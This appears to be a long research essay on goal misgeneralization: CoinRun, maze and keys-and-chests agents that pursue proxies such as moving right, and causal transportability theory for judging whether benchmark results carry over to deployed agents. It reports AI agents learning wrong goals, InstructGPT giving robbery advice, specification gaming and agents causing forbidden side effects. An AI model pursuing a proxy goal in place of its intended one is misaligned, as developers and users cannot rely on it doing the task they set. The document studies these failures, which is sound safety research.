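In the CoinRun experiment, the agent starts on the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained it on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right end, beside a wall. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it.

The agent's score alone could not establish this, because an agent that runs right often hits the coin by accident. The standard agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained beat their crude move-right policy by only 3.6 percentage points, a gap that skill at avoiding monsters could explain. The agent's behavior in particular levels was more informative. In one, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in plain view behind the agent.

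When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often in the test, and more random placement helped further. In a second game, a mouse trained to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Varying the position in training worked more slowly here. The researchers gradually enlarged the region around the corner where the cheese could appear, but the mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

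A third experiment removed position as a clue. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem). Whether this is a mistake depends on what the designer wanted, because the training rewards fit "yellow things" and "lines" equally well. For this kind of ambiguity in CoinRun, Armstrong and colleagues developed a method that produces two candidate rewards and shows an example of each to a person, who chooses between them. The 71.7% success rate reported earlier depended on that choice. Without it, an agent that pursued the average of the two rewards got the coin in 65.4% of levels.

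In the fourth game, the agent collects keys, each of which opens one chest, and is rewarded only for opening chests. Langosco and colleagues trained it with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it kept trying for the rest of the game to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. The agent may have learned to pursue keys for their own sake, rather than as a means to the reward, because it came across them more often than it was rewarded. A classifier can't make this mistake because it takes no intermediate steps to reach its answer.

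A single agent can also contain two different proxies. These agents had an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. In CoinRun, the critic had learned to value the end wall: its estimates were high near the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The actor had learned to move right. Langosco and colleagues showed this by making the wall permeable. If the actor had been aiming for the wall, it should have stopped there or come back to it, but in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

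### How much tuning the demonstrations took

Shah and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from specification gaming, in which a system exploits a flaw in the designers' reward. In goal misgeneralization, a system can learn a wrong goal even when the reward is correct.

In the post *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, the same team described how it found its examples. In one game, the team wanted an agent that would keep collecting shields after the monsters had gone, when it should have been collecting apples. At first the agent learned to run away from the monsters instead of picking up shields, so the researchers made the monsters faster. In other versions, the agent never learned to plan a path competently. A similar game about trees failed for a long time because the agent didn't learn to collect shields, and it worked only after the team removed the shields. The example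 in which the language model Gopher asks needless questions worked immediately.

The team also dropped many ideas. They don't give a number, and they warn that some details, recalled from memory, may be wrong. One idea was that a language model accustomed to summarizing news might learn to value stating facts about the world, and would then invent some when summarizing an essay that had none. The model did sometimes make up facts, but the overall impression was that "it does weird stuff", not that it was competently pursuing a goal.

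The published demonstrations are therefore a selected set, so they show that wrong goals can occur but not how often a misleading feature leads to one. The abandoned attempts matter for the second premise because they suggest that a model can generalize badly without acquiring anything that deserves to be called a goal. However, the post reports that two of the examples came from existing systems and didn't have to be engineered, so careful design doesn't fully explain the phenomenon.

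One of those two was InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but that would still give advice on robbing a grocery store. This looks like a wrong goal, but the people rating its answers during training were told to put helpfulness first, so they might have rewarded such advice. According to *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, whether this counts as goal misgeneralization depends on whether the raters would have preferred a polite refusal. Someone who builds a maze knows exactly what it rewards, but the intended objective of a model trained on human ratings may be uncertain, and without knowing that objective, one cannot say that the model learned a wrong goal.

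### How many exceptions training needs

Work on minimax regret by Abdel Sadek and colleagues shows why a small number of exceptions can't be relied on to teach an agent the right goal, though the 2% result in CoinRun might suggest otherwise. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly there and still do badly at the true goal, as in most mazes where the cheese is away from the corner.

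As explained earlier, a mouse that always goes to the corner can pass standard training if distinguishing mazes are rare enough. The same theorem covers how badly it can do in deployment. Suppose that 90% of the mazes there are distinguishing and that going to the corner can lower the mouse's score by more than 0.5 in each, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training could then produce a mouse that pursues the proxy perfectly and loses more than 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 on average. The theorem shows that this is possible, not that it is likely. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) similarly proves that if two goals call for the same behaviour throughout training but very different behaviour elsewhere, there is always some capable agent that fits the training and has the wrong goal.

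To test which goal agents learn, Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels in three grid worlds. One has cheese in a corner, another has cheese on a dish, with the dish as the proxy, and the third is a version of keys and chests. When the levels came from a fixed distribution, agents learned the wrong goal in the corner maze and in keys and chests until about 10% of levels were distinguishing, and in the dish maze until about 1% were.

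In the corner maze, the regret-based methods also needed only about 1% distinguishing levels, and some needed less. They keep a store of high-regret levels and train on those more often. As distinguishing levels became rarer, the methods found fewer of them to store and eventually failed as well. One method, ACCEL, also makes random edits to stored levels. If the edits could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, ACCEL was able to prevent the wrong goal even when the original training set had no distinguishing levels.

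Regret was harder to estimate in the keys-and-chests environment. Calculating it requires the best score achievable in a level, which a practical method has to estimate from the best score the agent has reached so far. In levels with many keys and few chests, agents rarely reached a high score by chance, so the estimates were too low and ACCEL overlooked the levels that mattered. It then did worse than training on a fixed distribution. When given the exact best scores, ACCEL was robust in all three grid worlds at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested.

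These thresholds do not carry over from one task to another. In CoinRun, 2% exceptions made a large difference, while the corner maze needed about 10%. In Waterbirds, even 5% was not enough for ordinary training to classify the rare groups reliably. Exceptions seem to help both classifiers and agents, but developers have to find out how many their own agent needs.

### Preferences that outlast the training that produced them

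The experiments so far test one proxy at a time. Brown and Young instead asked whether an agent's choices among many objects are consistent with each other. They trained 12 agents, each to reach a different coloured shape, such as a red cross. They then retrained a separate copy of each agent on each red or black object, which gave another 96. They tested all 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes for each pair, and recorded which object each agent reached first. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that no agent had trained on.

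If an agent has something like a ranking of objects, it should be possible to give every object a score such that

P(A chosen over B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Brown and Young fitted a score for each object to three quarters of the data and used the scores to predict which object the agents would choose more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses. Training had not required the agents to be this consistent, because they had trained in mazes with only one object.

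This is stronger evidence for goals than one surprising run to a corner, since a single set of scores accounts for hundreds of choices. But it doesn't settle whether the agents are more than devices, because a simple reflex to move towards whatever looks most like a cross would also produce consistent choices.

The agents tended to generalize by shape more than by colour, which Brown and Young link to a known tendency of convolutional networks, the type used for images. But the agent that preferred the yellow gem to the red line generalized by colour, and it also used a convolutional network. Even in small mazes, knowing the type of network isn't enough to predict which proxy an agent will learn.

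As reported earlier, preferences from the first round of training persisted through the second. To explain why, Brown and Young built a model that they call latent policy gradients. It gives each feature a weight, and an object's value is the sum of the weights of its features. Training on a goal changes the weights of that goal's features until its value reaches a fixed target. If all features are equally easy to learn, the rule is

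w_new = w + [(target − φ·w) / |φ|²] φ

where w is the list of weights and φ is a list with a 1 for each feature the goal has and a 0 for each it lacks. With a target of 2 and all weights starting at zero, training first on a red cross and then on a red diamond gives these weights:

| Stage | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on the red cross | 1 | 1 | 0 |
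| After training on the red diamond | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The second round adds little to the weight of "diamond" because "red" already supplies half of the target value. "Cross" keeps its weight because nothing in the second round lowers it. The red cross now has a value of 2.5 and the red diamond a value of 2, so if the agent goes to one of the two, the model predicts that it will choose the old goal, the cross, about 62% of the time. If the order of training is reversed, the model predicts that the agent will prefer the diamond.

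The full model also allows for some features being easier to learn than others and for the network confusing features with each other. It has 57 parameters, which Brown and Young fitted to 298 agents, including some that trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. When they fitted it only to agents with one round of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of training did nearly as well, so order probably explains a fairly small part of the differences between agents. Each agent came from a single training run, and all used the same type of network on the same kind of maze.

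A benchmark can miss the proxy if it tests only the final round of training. An agent trained to reach a red diamond, and tested only on whether it reaches red diamonds, would pass while still preferring crosses.

### Whether the goal is in the agent or in the description

All of these results are open to the objection that "goal" is just a word observers use to summarize behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) develop this objection in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. If a mouse in a maze heads for a piece of cheese, its goal might be that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and its path is the same in each case. If the maze has no cheese, all paths are equally good, so wandering looks the same as seeking cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a measurement only shows how well a formal model fits a system.

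Orseau and colleagues had already accepted part of this, since they describe their probabilities as subjective and dependent on the observer's background knowledge. But this may matter little for evaluating a benchmark. A developer only needs to rule out descriptions of an agent's goal that predict different behaviour in deployment, not find the one true description, and an experiment can often do that. "Move right" and "move to the wall" fit the original CoinRun levels equally well, and the test with a permeable wall distinguished them. That test could not distinguish "move right" from "get away from the start", and neither could any other test on levels that run from left to right.

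*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a more general test. If an agent does something to bring about an outcome, it should act differently when the outcome is guaranteed anyway. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the standard CoinRun agent, it still carried on to the end of the level, so it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did adapt to the coin's location. The test requires that the observer and the agent share a model of the environment and that the observer can change enough of that environment, conditions that are easy to meet in a platform game.

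Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a mouse that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese somewhere in the five-by-five area at the top right. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate. The mouse reached the cheese in roughly 71% of them, so "goes to the corner" is a poor summary of its behavior. Three distance measurements predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when it was closer in a straight line to the point where the routes separate, even when the number of steps was the same. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues.

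They then found 11 channels, out of 128 at one stage of the network, whose activity follows the position of the cheese. In 200 mazes, they replaced the activity of these channels with activity recorded in other mazes. The mouse's most likely move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 values at that stage was often enough to send the mouse to a chosen spot, though this worked less well for spots far from its usual route to the corner.

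This partly answers the objection, because the preference for cheese corresponds to identifiable parts of the network that others can find and manipulate. How to describe that preference is still unclear. The mazes contained only one object, so a channel that seems to follow the cheese could equally be following whatever object is present. Telling these apart would require putting a second object in the maze.

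### Competence, sequence and choice

Classifier benchmarks usually don't measure competence separately. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues counted how often the agent died or got stuck separately from how often it missed the coin. Worst-group accuracy doesn't separate failures of competence from pursuit of the wrong goal. Results from deep feature reweighting partly fill this gap. The method works well on Waterbirds although it changes only the last layer, so the earlier layers must have kept much of what is needed to recognize the birds. This comes close to meeting Shah and colleagues' requirement that a little tuning be enough to get the model to do the intended task.

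An agent with the right goal can also fail through a lack of competence, because it has a false belief about its surroundings. For example, it may head confidently for the wrong square because its internal map is wrong. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore decodes a language model's internal map of a grid world and checks whether the model's moves make sense on that map.

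An agent's actions change what it faces next. This is harder to build into a classifier benchmark, because a classifier's answer has no effect on the next image. In the tree game from *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, the agent learned to chop trees as fast as possible and wiped them out, when the best policy was to cut them sustainably. The trees eventually grew back and the agent recovered, but with a small change to the game the loss would have been permanent. A low error rate per decision therefore doesn't rule out a serious failure if one early decision can determine all the later ones.

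Classifiers and agents are more comparable when both must choose between cues. A picture of a waterbird on land makes a network choose between two cues, much as the yellow gem and the red line did. A classifier benchmark can therefore be useful evidence about which features a similar network will pick up, and an agent that uses such a network for vision may well pick up the same ones. But a classifier only outputs a label, whereas the evidence that an agent has a goal is what it does when it is offered two objects at once, has its way blocked, or gets the coin without effort.

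## When a causal result carries over to another setting

The third premise is that the causes at work in a benchmark are also at work in a deployed agent. This may be partly true, since the two settings can share some causes and not others. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) sets out a theory for such mixed cases. A researcher must first state which mechanisms may differ between the setting of the experiment (the source) and the setting of the claim (the target). The theory then determines whether the researcher can calculate a causal effect in the target from experiments in the source, and what else they must measure.

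### Setting a cause by hand

The theory starts from a structural causal model, which consists of variables, a function for each variable that sets its value from its direct causes and background factors, and a probability distribution over the background factors. The causal graph has an arrow to each variable from each of its direct causes. Leaving out an arrow from z to y assumes that changing z while holding everything else fixed does not change y.

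The expression do(x) means an intervention that sets a variable to the value x. In the model, one replaces the function that normally sets the variable with the constant x and leaves the other functions unchanged. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y in this altered model. It can be very different from P(y | x), the share of cases with outcome y among those where x happened to occur.

Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, illustrate the difference with a clinic whose physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. In the model, treatment 0 cures exactly the youngest 40% of patients, and treatment 1 cures slightly fewer. Suppose it cures the youngest 30%. Then 37.5% of the patients who get treatment 1 recover, and none of those who get treatment 0 do. Treatment 1 looks better because the clinic gives it to younger patients,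 but 40% of all patients would recover if everyone got treatment 0, compared with 30% if everyone got treatment 1.

Comparing deployed agents has the same weakness, because developers who chose a careful training method may also have given their agents harder tasks. In a benchmark, researchers assign the method themselves and keep the tasks the same, so their results estimate P(y | do(x)) for the benchmark. They still have to find out whether the estimate holds in other settings.

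### Marking what may differ

Pearl and Bareinboim's main example is a randomized trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect on an outcome in each age group. The researchers want to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average and nobody can repeat the trial.

A selection diagram is the causal graph that the two settings share, with extra markers labelled S. An arrow from a marker to a variable means that the function that sets the variable, or its background factors, might differ between the settings. In this example, a marker points to age. No marker points to y, which is the more important assumption because it means that people of the same age respond to the treatment in the same way in both cities. A marker on x would be harmless, because although New Yorkers may seek treatment for different reasons, that doesn't change what the treatment does to someone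 who gets it.

The formal definition of transportability uses three kinds of information:

- P, the distribution of the variables that one would see by observing the source;
- I, the results of experiments in the source;
- P*, the distribution that one would see by observing the target.

The effect P*(y | do(x)) is transportable if P, I and P* determine its value in every model that fits the selection diagram. If two models fit the diagram and agree on P, I and P* but give different effects in the target, no calculation from those three can recover the correct effect.

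In the Los Angeles example, a weighted average is enough if age, z, meets a separation condition that Pearl and Bareinboim call S-admissibility. The arrows into x are first deleted from the graph, because the experimenters set x. In the resulting graph, the markers must give no further information about y once x and z are known. This holds if every path between a marker and y is blocked, where a path can follow arrows in either direction. A known variable blocks a path through it unless two arrows on the path meet head to head there. A variable where two arrows do meet head to head blocks the path unless that variable or something it affects is known.

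The formula then follows in four steps, where s* means that the markers are set to the target:

1. P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s*), by the meaning of the markers.
2. This equals Σ P(y | do(x), z, s*) P(z | do(x), s*), summed over the values of z, by the ordinary rules of probability.
3. This equals Σ P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x), s*), because the separation condition allows one to drop s* from the first factor.
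4. This equals Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z), because the treatment cannot change anyone's age.

The result is the transport formula:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

The first factor comes from the trial in Los Angeles and the second from a census of New York. Demographers have used this kind of reweighting for about a century, and the theory adds a condition under which it is valid.

The condition matters because reweighting by the wrong variable can introduce an error. Suppose the trial had recorded language skills instead of age, and that skills are correlated with age but do not affect the outcome. If the two cities have the same age distribution and differ only in how well people of a given age speak the language, the Los Angeles result applies to New York without adjustment. If the difference in skills reflects a real difference in age, the unadjusted result may be wrong. The recorded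 data can be identical in both cases, so it is impossible to tell from statistics alone which formula is right.

### A diagram for training methods

For the question of wrong goals, let x be the training method, y whether the agent pursues the intended goal when it conflicts with the proxy, and z how easily the proxy is learned in a task. Arrows run from both x and z to y. No arrow runs from x to z, because z depends on the task and the untrained model, which are fixed before anyone chooses a method. A marker points to z, since benchmark tasks and real tasks probably differ in how conspicuous their proxies are. For now, no marker points to y.

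There seems to be no published selection diagram that runs from a training method to the goal an agent pursues, so this diagram is an original application of the theory. The nearest precedents concern other systems. *Transfer Learning for Performance Modeling of Configurable Systems* (2019) uses selection diagrams to check whether a configuration option's effect on a program's performance carries over to another environment, and one of its programs is the machine-learning tool XGBoost. *Industrial-Grade Smart Troubleshooting through Causal Technical Language Processing* (2024) gives a transport formula for moving a fault-finding system from one fleet of equipment to another. In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (2026), Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues treat training choices for language models as interventions but don't use selection diagrams. *When benchmark inferences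 do not compose* treats selection diagrams as the stronger tool for causal claims and develops a broader audit for other kinds of claims.

In this example, a case is easy if the proxy is inconspicuous, so the agent seldom learns it, and hard if the proxy is conspicuous. The table uses invented numbers to show how often two training methods produce an agent that pursues the intended goal.

| | Method A | Method B |
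|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 95% | 85% |
| Hard cases | 60% | 80% |
| All cases, if 80% are easy | 88% | 84% |
| All cases, if 20% are easy | 67% | 81% |

Suppose method A succeeds on 95% of easy cases and 60% of the rest, while method B succeeds on 85% and 80%. On a benchmark where 80% of cases are easy, method A scores 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%, and method B scores 84%. If only 20% of cases in deployment are easy, method A scores 67% and method B scores 81%. The ranking reverses because the mix of cases changed, even though each method's success rate on each kind of case stayed the same.

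The methods tie when two thirds of the cases are easy, so to choose between them the developer only needs to know whether the share of easy cases in deployment is above or below that. But the benchmark's makers must publish the results for easy and hard cases separately, because nobody can reweight a single average. The developer must also be able to tell which cases are easy. K measures something similar for classifiers, but computing it requires group labels.

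Real comparisons can change in the same way. *SINGED* (2026) compares how often language-model agents cause forbidden side effects under two policies, deliberation and compare-all. On new examples of the benchmark's main task, these effects occurred in 22 of 108 trials with deliberation and 4 of 108 with compare-all. On held-out tasks, the counts were 26 of 60 and 25 of 60, so compare-all's advantage almost disappeared. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports that whether safety training increases or reduces harmful misalignment depends on how the environment is designed. Neither result shows whether the cause was a different mix of cases or a change in how the methods work.

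Even in this simple diagram, a hidden common cause of z and y would violate the separation condition. Suppose careful designers build tasks with inconspicuous proxies and also write accurate rewards, but nobody records how careful they were. Easy cases in the benchmark then tend to have accurate rewards. In deployment, the proxies might be inconspicuous for another reason, such as an automatic filter on the training data, and the rewards might be no more accurate than usual. Easy cases would then have different success rates in the two settings. On the graph, the arrows from the marker and from the designers' care both point to z, so conditioning on z opens a path between the marker and y.

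### When the training method changes z

The formula above requires that the method cannot affect z. This is reasonable if z is how easily the proxy can be learned, but not if z is how strongly the trained model relies on the proxy. That reliance is on the path from x to y, because the method affects it and it then affects the agent's goal.

Medicine has a similar problem with surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that stand in for an outcome that takes years to observe. Pearl and Bareinboim use cholesterol as an example. A trial may show that a drug's effect on cholesterol predicts its effect on heart disease. Manufacturers then start selling other products that lower cholesterol, and the drug's effect on cholesterol may no longer be the same. If z still meets the separation condition, the formula becomes

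P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | do(x))

The weights now differ by treatment because they describe how z responds to x in the target. If x and z have no hidden common cause, one can replace P*(z | do(x)) with P*(z | x) and estimate it from observational data alone.

Suppose the first row of the table gives success rates for models that rely on the proxy weakly, and the second row for models that rely on it strongly. In the target, 50% of the models trained with method A and 90% of those trained with method B rely on it weakly. The new formula gives 77.5% for method A and 84.5% for method B. A developer who used the first formula might pool the models and find that 70% rely on the proxy weakly. Applying that share to both methods gives 84.5% for A and 83.5% for B, which wrongly ranks A above B.

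The formula also shows how to combine evidence from different studies. One study could measure how each training method affects reliance on the proxy, and another could measure how that reliance affects the goal. In *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, Pearl (2012) gives a general condition under which this works: an effect can be calculated from several studies if it can be split into parts that are each transportable from at least one of them. He criticizes ordinary meta-analysis for taking weighted averages of studies that may measure different things. For AI agents, a classifier benchmark could supply a training method's effect on reliance only if that effect is the same in agents as in classifiers, or if one can correct for the difference.

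### When the mechanism itself differs

Once a marker that points to y is added, the success rates for each kind of case may differ between the benchmark and deployment. For example, a later stage of training might undo part of method B's benefit in hard cases while leaving method A unaffected.

In the invented example, suppose that method B's success rate in hard cases is 80% in the benchmark but only 50% in deployment. With 20% easy cases, its overall rate in deployment is 0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 50% = 57%, which is below method A's 67%. Reweighting the benchmark results can't produce this figure, because method B scored 85% on easy cases and 80% on hard ones, and any weighted average of those numbers lies between them. Running the benchmark more often wouldn't help either, since it would only make the estimates of the benchmark rates more precise, and the hard-case rate is different in deployment.

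Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, prove that the effect of x on y cannot be carried over from source to target in a diagram where x affects y, a hidden factor u affects both, and a marker points to y. In the proof, all variables are 0 or 1, u is a fair coin toss, and x always equals u unless someone intervenes. In the source, y is 1 exactly when x and u differ. There are two possible models of the target. In the first, y is 1 exactly when x and u match. In the second, y is always 1. Someone who only observes the target cannot tell the models apart, because x always matches u there and y is 1 either way. But if someone sets x to 1 regardless of u, y is 1 with probability one half in the first model and probability one in the second. The two models agree on every source experiment and every observation of the target,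 so no formula based on that evidence can give the right answer for both.

Without the hidden factor, P*(y | do(x)) would equal P*(y | x), so observing the target would be enough. Pearl and Bareinboim call such an effect trivially transportable, because calculating it doesn't require the source experiment. For a developer, this amounts to testing the deployed agents directly. The benchmark may help the developer design that test, but its scores can't replace it.

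*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) applies a similar uniqueness test to decisions. Benchmark evidence settles a decision only if all candidates with the same evidence call for the same action. In one of the paper's controlled experiments, prediction intervals contained the true value 94.98% of the time for the response the benchmark measured, but only 10.07% of the time for an unmeasured response that mattered in deployment.

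Leaving the marker off y is a strong assumption about what a language model's behaviour depends on. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a condition of this kind for models that make decisions on someone's behalf. If a model's behaviour depends only on the features of a situation that affect the payoffs, certain measures of error have the same expected value in any two settings with the same distribution of those features. If the wording of the task also affects the behaviour, an error that is small in a test suite may be large in deployment, even when the payoffs are the same.

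A marker on y rules out transport only if the mechanism may differ in any way. Pearl and Bareinboim note that their results are a worst-case analysis, and that assumptions about the form of a relationship can justify further inferences. Suppose deployment lowers every success rate in the table by 20 percentage points. With 20% easy cases, method A then succeeds 47% of the time and method B 61%. The reweighted benchmark rates would be 20 points too high, but they would still rank B above A. A claim about which method is better can therefore remain true under changes that would make a claim about how often agents fail false. Evidence that the drop is uniform would have to come from outside the benchmark.

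### Cases the benchmark never contained

Reweighting also fails if the target contains values of z that never occur in the source, because the formula then requires a success rate that nobody has measured. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018) states that every combination of relevant patient characteristics in the target population must have a positive probability of occurring in the trial. This condition is known as positivity, or overlap. *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference* (2025) describes a violation in a trial of medications for opioid use disorder, which could not represent Hispanic women with a history of using both amphetamines and benzodiazepines.

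Suppose that in deployment 20% of cases are easy, 50% are hard, and 30% have a proxy more conspicuous than any in the benchmark. The cases that the benchmark covers contribute 49 percentage points to method A's overall success rate and 57 to method B's. The remaining cases could add 0 to 30 points to either, so method A's overall rate lies between 49% and 79%, and method B's between 57% and 87%. Method A would be the better choice only if its success rate in the new cases were at least 27 points higher than method B's.

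A smaller gap in coverage may not change which method is better. If the new cases make up only 10% of the total and hard cases 70%, method A's rate lies between 61% and 71% and method B's between 73% and 83%, so method B is better whatever happens in the new cases.

*Overlap violations in external validity* (2024) uses the term "transportable population" for the part of the target population that an experiment can provide evidence about. What the researchers measured doesn't affect which cases belong to it. For example, if every benchmark task runs without long-term memory, the benchmark contains no evidence about how the methods perform with long-term memory, whether or not anyone recorded that it was missing.

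Researchers commonly respond to poor overlap in one of two ways, and *Transportability without positivity* (2023) finds problems with both. One is to restrict the claim to the cases the study covers, which leaves the original question unanswered. The other is to leave the troublesome variable out of the adjustment, which is safe only if the variable hardly matters. The paper proposes combining statistical estimates for the covered cases with a simulation model for the rest. Benchmark makers can also add the missing kinds of case if they know what they are, since building tasks with more conspicuous proxies, for example, is far easier than recruiting patients who were excluded from a medical trial.

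Some evidence suggests that language-model benchmarks cover a narrow range. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares two collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real chatbot conversations. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another between 3.1 and 3.5 times as much as they resembled the real queries. The paper notes that such benchmarks could still be close to real attacks, which are only a small part of ordinary use. Text similarity also doesn't measure overlap in z, because tasks that look very different can have equally conspicuous proxies, and tasks that look alike can still differ in z.

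### If nobody knows the graph

These calculations all require a causal diagram, and nobody can draw a reliable one for a deployed agent. The standard theory, as *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) describes it, assumes that the source and target differ only in a known set of mechanisms. No one knows which mechanisms differ for a language model trained in several stages and using tools on open-ended tasks. Bareinboim and Pearl suggest that algorithms could help infer a missing diagram from data, but Park and Lee note that observational data generally fit several diagrams. In the language-skills example, the formula depended on which diagram was chosen.

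Pearl and Bareinboim accept that the method requires more knowledge than an ordinary causal graph does. They reply that anyone who applies a result elsewhere already relies on assumptions of this kind, and that a diagram makes them visible. They complain that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". A paper may warn that its benchmark differs from real use and still recommend the winning method, without identifying the differences that would make the recommendation wrong. With a selection diagram, a critic can point to a particular missing marker and ask for evidence that justifies leaving it out. Someone who knows nothing about how the settings differ would have to put a marker on every variable, and then nothing would carry over from the source.

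A written list of assumptions would serve part of this purpose. AIhub's *healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (2026) describes BenchmarkCards, which list what a benchmark assumes about conversations, human behaviour and outcomes. In its example of medical assistance from language models, performance was 95% in evaluation and 34% in deployment. A list is easier to write than a diagram, but it doesn't show whether the available measurements are enough to correct for the differences between settings.

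Partial knowledge can also give bounds when an exact answer is impossible. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) search for the causal model in which a classifier does worst, among those that fit both the source data and the selection diagram. That worst-case error is an upper bound on the classifier's error in the target, as long as the diagram is correct.

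They tried this on Colored MNIST, with a diagram in which only the mechanism that sets the colour may change. The classifier from ordinary training had a worst-case error of about 95%. GroupDRO, the worst-group method of Sagawa and colleagues, had 90%, and the method of Arjovsky and colleagues had 65%, so all three were worse than guessing. A classifier trained on greyscale images had a worst-case error of 25%, which matches the share of randomly flipped labels. That bound depends on the diagram having no marker on the label, which means the link between digits and labels is assumed not to change. If that link could also change in any way, the greyscale classifier's worst-case error would be 100%.

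In another example, Jalaldoust and colleagues compare three simple classifiers. The first uses the direct causes of the label together with an unstable feature, and its error is 1% and 4% in two source settings but 49% in a target setting. The second uses only the direct causes, and its error is 20% in all three settings. The third uses a feature that the label helps to cause, and its error stays between 3% and 5% because the mechanism behind that feature doesn't change. Whether a feature is safe to rely on therefore depends on whether the mechanism behind it changes between settings, and a feature can be reliable without being a cause of the label.

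A developer can use a rougher bound to compare the two training methods. With 20% easy cases, method B leads by 81% to 67%. If every success rate differs by less than 7 percentage points between the benchmark and deployment, method B stays ahead, even if all the changes favour method A. The developer then has to justify only the 7-point limit, not a complete causal graph. A developer who thinks later training could shift the rates by 30 points can't choose between the methods from the benchmark alone.

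If the shape of the graph is uncertain too, one can compare the conclusions from all the graphs that remain plausible. Park and Lee do this for decision problems where the data fit several graphs. Their algorithm searches for the sets of variables that could be the best to intervene on in at least one of those graphs. A decision-maker can then ignore the other sets without knowing which graph is right. Park and Lee also use data from other settings to bound the reward of each action in the target setting, which can rule out more actions before anyone tries them. Frauen and colleagues propose using bounds in a related way, to limit the probability that a model takes harmful actions in untested conditions.

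Bounds from source data are most useful before a developer has much data from the target setting. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) gives a simple case in which source data can't determine the answer for the target exactly but still narrow the range of possible answers. Once the sample from the target is large enough, it narrows that range further than the source data can.

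## What the experimental sciences say about extrapolation

Psychologists, biologists and economists applied experimental results outside the laboratory long before there was a formal theory of transportability, and they rarely had a reliable causal graph. Their arguments about when such extrapolation is reasonable apply quite well to constructed benchmarks.

### Experiments that need not resemble the world

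*In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983), by the psychologist Douglas Mook, argues that many experimenters never intended to predict ordinary life. Mook was replying to critics who complained that the tasks and student volunteers in laboratory psychology were nothing like ordinary life. He argued that an experiment can show that something can happen, even if it rarely does. It can also test a theory by checking whether people behave in the laboratory as the theory predicts they will there.

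Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, defends this view with an example. A driver finds the road wet and supposes that it has rained. If so, the leaves at the top of a ten-metre tree beside the road should be wet too. Wet leaves would be better evidence of rain than a wet street in the next town, because leaves are so unlike a road. Someone washing the street could explain a second wet street about as well as rain could, but washing is an unlikely explanation for wet treetops.

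Colored MNIST and Waterbirds can test a theory in the same way. One such theory is that ordinary training makes a network rely on a misleading feature only if that feature predicts the training labels better than the intended one does. Colored MNIST fits this theory, but Waterbirds refutes it, because the network there relied on the background even though the bird's species predicted the labels better. The refutation doesn't depend on the Waterbirds task having a practical use.

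Mook's defence covers the first of the five claims that a benchmark might support, that the failure can occur, but only part of the second, about mechanism. An artificial experiment can refute a general theory of how networks pick up proxies, but if the result agrees with the theory, then on Chow's account the theory has merely survived a test. We still wouldn't know whether the same mechanism operates in a deployed agent. The other three claims are about which method will work better, how often agents will fail and what goal a particular agent is pursuing. The defence doesn't cover them because they all involve predictions outside the experiment.

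Chow contrasts theory tests with early agricultural research, which tested fertilizer on trial plots to find out whether farmers should use it. The treatment was the same fertilizer that farmers would buy, so it mattered whether the soil and seeds were typical. A comparison of training methods is much more like a fertilizer trial than climbing a tree.

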